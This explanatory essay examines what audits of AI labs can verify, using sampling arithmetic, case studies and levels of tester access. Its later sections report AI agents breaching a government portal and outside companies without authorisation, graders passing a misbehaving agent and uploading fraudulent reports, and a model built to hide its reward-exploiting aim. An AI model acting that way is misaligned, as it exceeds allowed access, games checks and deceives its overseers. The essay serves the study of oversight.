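| Data workers at contractors | "The workers in our sample received at least the agreed hourly rate and had access to the promised counselling." | "The lab treats its data workers well." |
| Training data | "The lab holds a valid licence for each dataset that it lists as licensed." | "Everyone whose work the lab used would have agreed." |
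| Staff who raise concerns | "The anonymous reporting channel works, and no contract we read forbids staff to contact regulators." | "Nobody at the lab is afraid to speak." |
| Safety framework | "The lab ran the tests that its framework requires before release." | "The model is safe." |
| AI systems that might have interests | "The lab commissioned the welfare assessment it had promised and summarised the result accurately." | "The model is content." |

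Data workers' pay is easier to audit than their psychological support, because wage laws and contracts specify an amount. If a contract promises counselling to someone who labels descriptions of child abuse all day, an auditor can check whether the counsellor exists and whether workers lose pay by going. Whether the counselling is enough is a clinical question unless the contract sets something measurable, such as a limit on hours of exposure. An auditor who never leaves the lab may not be able to check even pay, because the lab's records could show what it paid the contractor but not what the contractor paid the workers. The lab would have to write a right of inspection into its contracts, as clothing brands do with factories.

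Licensing and consent need different criteria. An auditor can check whether a lab has a licence, because a licence is a document. If there is none, the auditor can report that and leave a court to decide whether the lab needed one. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content, and an auditor can check both. Consent is harder to audit. Someone who posted stories on a website in 2009 may have accepted terms that allowed the site to pass the stories on, without imagining that a company would train a machine on them. An auditor can read those terms but can't say whether accepting them was consent as the writer would understand it.

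Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that dealing with biased training data or the appropriation of copyrighted work means examining how the lab collected its data and trained on it. Researchers have defined such data audits, but model audits often leave them out, and testing the finished model won't settle either problem.

Staff protection has a firmer legal basis in California, where SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against employees in safety roles who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. An auditor can read employment and severance contracts and send a test report through the channel. Retaliation is much harder to prove, because a lab that dismisses an engineer a month after a complaint will probably give some other reason. An auditor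 also can't tell from an empty complaints log whether staff have no concerns or are afraid to report them. A confidential survey would give better evidence, although staff may not be willing to tell an outsider everything.

A safety framework mixes definite steps with matters of judgement. Anthropic's framework sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the first if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the second if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model above the first threshold and below the second, a judgement the company held "with some uncertainty". An auditor could check that staff ran the tests and applied the safeguards that followed from the judgement. An auditor who endorsed the judgement itself would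 be giving a second expert opinion rather than verifying it, though that opinion may be useful.

A standard with a number in it can still be hard to audit. Anthropic also watches for the point at which AI doubles the pace of its own development, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. To check this, an auditor would first have to decide how to measure the pace of research, and then determine how fast it would have gone without AI.

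### Can anyone audit the treatment of an AI system?

The last subject in the table is the hardest to audit, because nobody knows whether an AI system has interests that a lab could harm. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) lists philosophers who argue that current or near-future systems have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, and others who are sceptical.

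One outside group, Eleos AI Research, has tried to gather evidence anyway. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Eleos interviewed the model at length about its welfare, its moral status and whether it consented to deployment. Eleos worked mainly with an intermediate version and then checked its findings on the final one.

The model readily described itself as having experiences, with phrases such as "I feel satisfied", but usually added that it didn't know whether the experience was real. When asked directly, it rated its welfare as positive, assuming it had any. It consented to deployment only on certain conditions, which depended on the question. If the interviewer mentioned AI welfare, the model asked for welfare tests, monitoring, ways to opt out and an independent representative. When the prompt was more general, it asked for safety guarantees, better accuracy and openness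 towards users.

Eleos also found that simple changes in prompting could make the model claim that it was a person and that people were wrong to deny it, or dismiss the idea that it had any welfare. This badly weakens the favourable answers. If a factory worker called the job pleasant or unbearable depending on how the inspector phrased the question, the inspector would stop relying on interviews. Eleos was unsure whether the interviews gave reliable insight into the model's welfare, and offered them as limited evidence and a useful precedent. Anthropic added that it had trained the model to be helpful to users, not to report its internal states accurately.

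Anthropic's own experiment relied less on what the model said about itself. Staff repeatedly gave the model two tasks, told it to do whichever it preferred, and ranked the tasks by how often it chose them. Some of the options were to do nothing or to end the interaction. About 87% of harmful tasks ranked below those options, compared with about 8% of beneficial ones. An auditor could re-run the experiment and confirm the figures. But the figures measure only what the model picks, and safety training could produce the same pattern in a system that feels nothing.

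Eleos's work was an evaluation, in the sense used earlier, because it had no standard that the lab could pass or fail. Anyone who wants an audit has to choose a standard, and influential people want opposite ones. *Claude's Constitution*, the document that Anthropic uses to shape the model's character, tells Claude that its moral status is deeply uncertain. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, maintains that AI systems are not conscious. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) argues that labs must not train them to act as though they were, partly because a system that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. An auditor applying that rule would fail Anthropic for telling Claude that its moral status is uncertain, while an auditor concerned about AI interests might praise Anthropic for it.

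A lab could also easily game a standard based on what models say about their welfare, because the lab trains the models. In 2026, *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argued that Claude Opus 4.7 answered welfare questions as if someone had trained it how to answer them.

An auditor could still check some modest things. Since August 2025, Anthropic has let certain Claude models end abusive conversations. An auditor could count how often they do so, a figure that Goa notes Anthropic has not published. An auditor could also compare a lab's summary of an outside assessment with the original. When Eleos assessed a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to correct its published account of the findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

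### Ethics-based auditing at AstraZeneca

Many companies have adopted ethical principles that are less definite than a precise promise but more definite than a contested value. Mökander and Floridi use the term ethics-based auditing for a structured check of whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with such principles. The auditor takes the principles as given. To see how this works in practice, Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an audit in late 2021.

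AstraZeneca had published its principles a year earlier. The principles committed the company to using data and AI in ways that were private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. "Fair" is too vague to audit on its own, so the company broke each principle into more concrete statements. Under fairness, for instance, it promised to try to use robust, inclusive datasets. The auditors could then ask how staff had collected, cleaned and processed the data for a given system. They came from a professional services firm that Mökander and Floridi had agreed not to name.

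The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and looked at selected projects in depth, using interviews and sample documents. They did not examine code or datasets, or test any model's output, and one employee who took part wondered what the audit had to do with AI.

Much of the difficulty came from deciding what the principles applied to. One manager objected that their team did no AI, only long-established statistics. AstraZeneca gave up on a general definition and wrote a list of examples. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test in a data analysis. This was sensible, but it left the company without a full inventory of its AI systems. The auditors therefore relied on the business to identify projects for the in-depth reviews, and a manager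 could have steered them away from a problematic one.

Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the training data for systems the company had bought from suppliers, either. One participant had asked an outside partner for the data and did not get it. An auditor asking a lab about its contractors' data workers could face the same problem.

Mökander and Floridi conclude that an audit of this kind can verify claims about a company's quality management but not how its AI systems affect people over time. They also found that the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up ways to follow them, but they did not measure whether any AI system behaved better as a result. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. Three contributors to a companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024),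 worked in the AstraZeneca office that had helped to build the system under discussion. Their favourable remarks about it call for some caution, but the frank account of what the auditors couldn't see is probably more reliable because it comes from people with a reason to leave it out.

### Do self-chosen standards give companies cover?

AstraZeneca wrote the principles, commissioned the auditor and was the audience for the results. Manheim and colleagues think arrangements like this can do harm. They argue that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", which makes a company look safer than it is. They consider external audits better, but only with credible standards. Standards written by the industry lack credibility and undermine other efforts, though a company can still advertise that it met them.

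Mökander and Floridi would reply that the alternative is often no audit at all. The draft European legislation at the time required third-party assessment only for certain high-risk systems, and most AI systems fell outside that category. They see ethics-based audits as adding to the law by covering conduct that is legal but still deserves scrutiny. The preparations at AstraZeneca also suggest that even a company's own principles can change what its managers do.

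This argument supports carrying out such audits better than it supports advertising them. An audit gives the company cover when readers take "independently audited" to mean that an outsider approved of its ethics. A report that prints the company's principles beside the conclusion and identifies who wrote them gives much less cover than a badge on a website.

Manheim and colleagues want an independent AI Audit Standards Board to write the criteria and keep revising them. They argue that a fixed standard goes out of date too quickly, and that one suited to ChatGPT at its release in 2022 would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. A board would take the choice of standard away from the companies, but it would still have to decide what counts as fair, and auditors would have to apply that definition.

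### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried writing a criterion itself. According to Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, its Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and the main figure in it is the impact ratio:

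impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.28, and the impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes the 0.70 and sends out its notices has complied, although other discrimination laws still apply. The auditor can attest to the ratio, but it doesn't show whether the tool is biased or the women who applied had, say, less relevant experience.

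Even the ratio is less definite than it looks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Although no ratio can exceed 1 by definition, 54% of the audits contained one that did, mostly because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. One audit used applicant scores from a random-number generator. Employers could also rely on data pooled from other companies, so an employer's published audit might include few or none of its own applicants.

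Missing data was a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above another 20 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 28 out of 120 and the ratio would drop to 0.58. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 48 out of 120 and the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

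Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote in the published version of its audit that the audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but that version didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one of them needs an audit, and each company decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report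 can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

Employers with poor results also had a reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for failing to publish at $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio could help to start a discrimination case that costs far more. This may be why 96% of the ratios in the reports they found were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both figures can be true because a single report can contain dozens of ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect many audits.

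The city's enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who examined the first two years of enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". The responsible city agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. It has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

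## What can an audit of a lab's processes establish?

Suppose a lab promises to release no model until its chief risk officer has signed the model's risk assessment. This promise is among the easiest in AI to audit because it names a person, an action and a deadline. Two auditors who saw the same signature and release date would agree on whether the lab had kept it. But a lab may release hundreds of versions in a year, so determining how reliably it kept the promise would take an auditor a lot of work.

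### Fixing the scope

The auditor and the lab first agree on which parts of the company and what period the audit covers, and on what counts as a release. Putting a new model into the public app clearly counts, but they also have to decide whether it counts when the lab lets its own staff use a model, gives a partner an early version, or loosens a filter on a model already on sale. The lab has a reason to prefer a narrow definition, because its promises about releases don't apply to anything the definition leaves out.

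OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023. According to a letter to the company from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, a new version of Microsoft's Bing was already using the model in a test in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied this at first but reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee reported it. An auditor who counted only OpenAI's own launches as releases could have missed the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust an audit's scope as issues emerge, which would let them add a partner's test that they found during the audit.

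Suppose the auditor and the lab define a release broadly, as any new version or change of safeguards that reaches someone outside the team that built it. The lab's register lists 800 releases for the year.

### From the promise to the controls

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe how a company can translate each promise into objectives and then into controls, meaning the policies, procedures and technical measures that are supposed to achieve them. For the promise about signatures, the controls might be:

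- The release software refuses to publish a version until the officer has signed.
- The assessment identifies the exact version and lists the tests behind it.
- A deputy, named in writing, signs when the officer is away.
- Anyone who overrides the software has to tell the board of directors within a day.

An auditor can answer yes or no for each of these, but many real promises are too vague for that. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. The company can't break this promise, because "may" allows it to seek input or not. Homewood and colleagues would prefer a condition, such as a test score above which the company has to consult an expert. Until a lab rewrites such a clause, the auditor can only report that there is nothing definite to check.

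The PCAOB's *AU Section 319*, an older American auditing standard, calls for evidence about both the design of a control and its operation. A control is well designed if the lab's promise would be kept as long as everyone followed the control. It operates if people followed it throughout the period being audited.

To check the design, the auditor can follow one release from the first draft of the assessment to the moment customers can use the model. If the release software checks only that a signed file exists, an engineer could attach last month's assessment to this month's model, and the model would still pass the check. Or the officer's deputy might be the head of product, who wants the launch to go ahead. The auditor can find both faults without knowing whether anyone has exploited them.

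A sound rule can also fail in practice, and an auditor who reads only the rule would miss the failure. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and its policy was to keep that reasoning out of the scoring used to train them. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post about the company's May 2026 announcement, some training runs accidentally broke this policy. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected models had become harder to monitor. It corrected the scoring, expanded its automated detection and asked three outside groups to review its analysis.

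### Sampling the records

If the signatures and release times are in two databases, a computer can compare all 800 in seconds. It takes a person much longer to confirm that each assessment covers the right version and that the tests behind it took place. The auditor therefore does the full check on a random sample.

If the lab broke its promise in 5% of releases, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ones would all show no breach is 0.95^59, or about 0.05. So an auditor who finds no breach in 59 randomly chosen releases can say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 5%. The 95% means that a sample of this size would include a breach more than 95% of the time if the breach rate were 5% or more, not that there is a 95% chance that the lab is honest.

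The same calculation gives the sample size for other breach rates:

sample size = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − breach rate), rounded up

| Breach rate to rule out | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Accountants use nearly the same numbers. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, describes an auditor who can tolerate a deviation rate of 5% and finds no deviations in 60 items. The auditor may accept that result, but might not if the sample contained two or more deviations. An auditor who found one breach in 59 items could not claim 95% confidence that a lab's breach rate was below 5%, because a lab with a 5% rate would show one breach or none about 20% of the time. The auditor would need a sample of at least 93 items to make that claim with one breach.

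The selection has to be random and should cover the whole year. If the auditor visits in October and samples only releases up to September, the sample will not include any rush of launches before Christmas.

A 5% limit may also be far too high for an AI lab. Five per cent of 800 releases is 40, and one of those could be a model that helps somebody build a weapon. When accountants test account balances, the PCAOB expects them to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling. An auditor at a lab could likewise check every major new model and sample the minor changes.

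Sampling saves little work on a short list. Suppose that 40 of the 800 releases are major ones and that two of those 40 lack a signature. A random sample of 20 would miss both about 24% of the time, since (20 × 19) ÷ (40 × 39) = 0.24. To bring that below 5%, the auditor would have to check 31 of the 40, and checking them all would take little more work. This calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which ASTM (2023), a standards organisation, uses to work out how many faulty cases a finite list could still contain when a sample finds none.

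### What the list leaves out

This arithmetic applies only to releases on the register. Suppose staff also released 50 versions without registering them, and nobody signed for any of those. If all 800 registered releases were signed, the true breach rate would be 50 out of 850, or 5.9%, but an auditor who checked the whole register would find no breach. A bigger sample doesn't help, because it can't include the 50 missing releases. The omissions are also unlikely to be random, since someone who skips the signature in a hurry may well skip the register too.

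The PCAOB warns that auditors can't detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and tells them to start from a source that includes the omissions. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, an accountant picks shipping documents and checks that each has a matching sales record. An auditor at a lab could pick model versions from server logs or customers' bills and look for each one in the register. This works unless whoever kept a release off the register could also keep it out of the logs and bills.

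Incidents are harder to list than releases, because a model may misbehave without anyone at the lab knowing. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had done things nobody had authorised. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

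Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after looking back over billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. An auditor who read OpenAI's entire incident log in July would not have found the breach, because OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed it yet. Asking the Australian authorities wouldn't have helped either, because their security agencies had failed to detect the breach before OpenAI told them, according to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026).

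After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into outside companies months earlier. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) use these cases to argue for licensed verification organisations, because they think no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. A verifier who read only the incident log would also have missed them. It would have needed the right to search the raw records of what the models did.

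Staff can also notice a problem and leave it off the list. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* notes that OpenAI teams observed misbehaving agents in late May and did not raise the alarm. The company has since admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

In another case, outsiders found an incident that OpenAI had left off its public list. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. Like the accountant with the shipping documents, they worked from records that someone else held. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports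 OpenAI's statement that it had considered the episode similar to ones it had already shared, and that there was no clear standard yet for reporting such behaviour. Without a standard for what belongs on a list of incidents, an auditor can't say whether the list is complete.

An auditor can still check how hard a lab looks for incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI began a new internal process in September for reporting safety issues. Forlini reports that the company has also extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. An auditor could verify both changes and stage a harmless incident to see whether it reaches the log.

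But a monitor can run continuously and still miss misbehavior. In one of the June cases, an automated grader marked some of the misbehaving agent's answers as correct. In October, another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. When AI systems help write the log, an auditor has to test those systems too.

### Interviewing staff and comparing sources

Interviews can uncover some of what the records leave out. An auditor who had spoken to the right OpenAI teams in early June might have heard about the agents those teams saw in late May. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about breaches they haven't reported to senior managers.

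The question "Do you always wait for the signature?" encourages a yes. An auditor will probably learn more by asking the engineers who publish the models to describe the last time a signature came late, and then asking the officer separately. Even a frank answer needs other evidence to support it. Open Exam Prep's *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for accountants, warns that asking people is not enough to show that a control worked. The auditor should also inspect documents, watch the control in use and repeat the procedure.

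Staff may say little because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues add that employees who share in the rewards of a release have a collective interest in silence. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers over what it described as a breach of trust. The researchers said this would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responds to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Whoever is right, employees who have followed the dispute may be more careful about what they tell outside auditors.

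The auditor therefore compares sources that different people control. For a single release, these might include the time of the signature, the first customer request in the server logs, the officer's calendar and the messages between the teams. If the officer signed at 2 p.m. but customers were already using the model at 9:30 that morning, the lab broke its promise, regardless of what the register shows. If the officer was on a plane at 2 p.m., someone else may have used the officer's account.

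Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, illustrates the risk of relying on a single source. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, the company's former technology chief, testified that Altman had once wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no. An auditor who accepted the same assurance from Altman would have recorded a legitimate exception to the rule. Asking the lawyers for their written advice could have shown whether they had given any.

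### Reporting the exceptions

Suppose the auditor has checked 59 releases. The officer signed 57 of the assessments on time and signed another two days late, and the lab can't find the last one. The PCAOB tells auditors to ordinarily count an item they can't check as a deviation. Otherwise, a lab could hide a breach by losing the file. So the auditor counts two breaches in 59 and can't say the breach rate is below 5%.

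The auditor also has to find out why each breach happened. A signature may be late because the officer was ill and nobody had appointed a deputy, which the lab can fix quickly. It is much more serious if the head of product ordered the launch to go ahead without a signature. Both would count as one late signature, so the report should give the cause of each breach as well as the total.

The auditor has to report that the lab broke its promise to get a signature before release. The lab may object that the late signature did no harm because the model was safe. This objection has some merit, since the PCAOB itself says that a payment without a recorded approval may still have been properly authorised. The auditor can add that they know of no harm, but must still report the broken promise.

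A reader can judge the result only if the report gives the definition of a release, the source of the list, the sample size and the checks the auditor couldn't make. For example, the auditor might write that they compared the register with the server logs but had no access to partners' records.

Even experienced auditors often gather too little evidence about controls. Inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board examined 309 audits of large companies in 2010 and found that in 46 of them (15%), the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls (PCAOB, 2013). Auditors of AI labs have far less practice and no comparable board to check their work.

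### What process audits verify well and badly

Process audits work best on things that leave a dated record. An auditor can verify that a document exists, who signed it and when. Sometimes an outsider can do this without access to the lab. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Readers could check whether the documents were on the company's website, but that check could not establish whether their absence broke the law.

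Spending and staffing are also fairly easy to verify, because invoices, payrolls and computing bills record them. If a lab promises to give a tenth of its computing power to safety research, the auditor can add up the computing hours. It is harder to decide what counts as safety research. A lab could double its reported safety staff by renaming a team, so the auditor should ask what the people on the payroll do.

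It is much harder to audit whether a lab follows its safety processes sincerely. In 2024, OpenAI invited employees to a party for its GPT-4o model before safety testing had begun. An unnamed source complained, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the launch would be safe. An auditor could have confirmed the date of the invitation, but that alone wouldn't prove that managers would have ignored a bad result, because companies have to plan launches in advance. Similarly, if an officer has signed 800 assessments and never refused one, the officer may sign anything, or staff may wait until a model is ready before submitting it.

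The quality of a judgement is also difficult to check from records. If the officer signed a 90-page assessment ten minutes after receiving it, the auditor has good reason to doubt that the officer read it. Even if the officer took three days, the auditor knows only that there was time to read it. To judge whether signing was wise, the auditor would need to understand the risk at least as well as the officer did.

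A process audit may miss unrecorded decisions. The PCAOB notes that sampling generally doesn't apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence, and a decision not to run a test may leave none. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees who know a reviewer will read their messages may move sensitive discussions to untraceable channels, so the audit can make this problem worse.

### Can a lab follow every procedure and still release a harmful system?

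A lab can keep a promise to have an officer sign its risk assessments and still release a dangerous model, without anyone cheating. Suppose the officer signs every assessment on time, but the lab's framework covers only catastrophic risks. The assessment of a new chatbot would then deal with weapons and cyberattacks and never mention self-harm. If the chatbot encouraged a distressed teenager to attempt suicide, an auditor would still find every signature in place. The officer could also accept a serious danger that the assessment describes accurately, because the promise requires a signature but doesn't require the risk to be low.

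A model can also cause harm before it is released. The agent that entered the Australian portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, according to Information Age. Even a perfect record of pre-release sign-offs at OpenAI would not have prevented the breach.

Procedures may even make people less careful if they treat a signature as proof that somebody else has checked. Audits could have the same effect, and Brundage and colleagues call for high quality standards so that AI auditing doesn't become a "checkbox exercise".

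The best reply is that good procedures can't guarantee safety, but they make harm less likely and failures traceable. The signature rule requires someone to write down the risks before release and gives a particular person the power to block it. Labs do sometimes hold models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit. That research comes from other fields, so the effect at AI labs could differ.

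The events of 2026 better support the argument about traceability. OpenAI and Anthropic could find months-old incidents because they had kept records of what their models did. If a released model causes harm, investigators can use the signed assessment to work out whether the tests missed the danger, staff left a warning out, or the officer read the warning and signed anyway. The lab would need to improve its tests in the first case and perhaps replace the officer in the last. But this mainly helps prevent later failures, and the first one could kill thousands of people.

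The reply also assumes that the procedures are good, which a compliance audit doesn't establish. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance audit from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework and the way the lab carries it out are enough to control the risks.

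## What can tests of the AI system itself establish?

Suppose a lab claims that its new model doesn't know enough to help anyone make a biological weapon, and that the model would refuse if asked. Someone has to test the model to find out whether either claim is true, because an auditor could find every signature in place and still not know.

Claims about a model's safeguards and claims about its dangerous knowledge need different tests. If a model refuses a thousand dangerous questions, its safeguards worked on those questions, but it may still have the knowledge to answer them. How much an outside tester can learn about either claim depends on what the lab lets the tester do.

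### What each kind of access allows

A tester with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers. The tester might ask about pathogens in many different wordings and try to talk the model out of refusing. A single dangerous answer disproves the claim that the model always refuses. If none comes, the tester can report only that these attempts failed. The lab can also lend the tester a version without the training that makes the model refuse, or switch off the filters around the model. This lets the tester examine what the model knows as well as whether it refuses, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still counts it as black-box access.

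Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who can read it have a better chance of working out whether a model can't answer or won't. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions. But the written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, so finding nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that the model behaved well. Some labs also show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning.

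Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. Labs often try to train dangerous abilities out of a model, and testers can use fine-tuning to check whether they succeeded. If a little extra training brings an ability back, the model never really lost it, and anyone who stole the weights could recover it too. Fine-tuning therefore helps testers estimate the most a model could do.

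With white-box access, the tester can examine and alter the model's internals, and can calculate rather than guess which changes to an input push the model towards failure. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that may tell users what they want to hear about politics. A black-box tester can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but only on questions the tester thinks to ask. If a white-box tester found that nothing inside the model distinguished the two groups, that would be much stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. Researchers can't yet read a model's internals well enough to do this. In April 2025, the Google DeepMind paper judged such methods to be very far from reliable enough to settle whether a model is safe to release.

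Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to a lab's training data, code, documents and internal test results. This access can help a tester trace a fault to its cause and avoid repeating tests the lab has already run.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester could report |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read answers | "The model gave this dangerous answer" or "our attempts produced none" |
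| Visible reasoning | Read the steps before the answer | "The model seems to have known the answer and withheld it" |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on chosen examples | "After this much training, the model could do this" |
| White-box | Examine and alter the internals | "We found an internal signal that goes with this behaviour" |
| Outside-the-box | Read data, code and internal results | "The fault comes from this part of the training data" |

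Writers define the levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, a middle category, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box access. An audit report should therefore say exactly what the testers could do.

An audit report should also say how long the testers had. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. With so little time, testers mostly have to rely on existing tests and can seldom build new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

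### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that querying a model and observing its outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and will probably miss failures that need an unusual trigger. The tester also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a safe answer may come from a filter that the lab could later remove. And a lab that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without correcting the underlying fault.

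Casper and colleagues quote Google as telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs against outputs. They call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a position between Google's and theirs. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that such access exposes fewer secrets and works on any model, however it was built. It leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

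### The hidden-objective experiment

To find out what auditors could discover, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with a secret aim and asked four teams to look for it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

Labs often use a second model, called a reward model, to score their main model's answers during training. The scoring may have flaws, such as favouring longer answers, and the main model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues wrote documents describing about 50 invented flaws, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained their model on these documents. They then trained it to give answers that a reward model with these flaws would score highly, even where the answers made no sense, and to hide that it was doing so.

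Four teams tried to find a model's aim without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams could study the model's internals and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

This result seems to support Casper and colleagues, but the fourth team lacked both the internals and the data, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. The data may also have been more useful here than it would be in a real audit. Marks and colleagues planted the aim using documents that described it, so auditors could find the explanation by searching the data. If a real model picked up a bad aim by accident, its training data might contain no such explanation.

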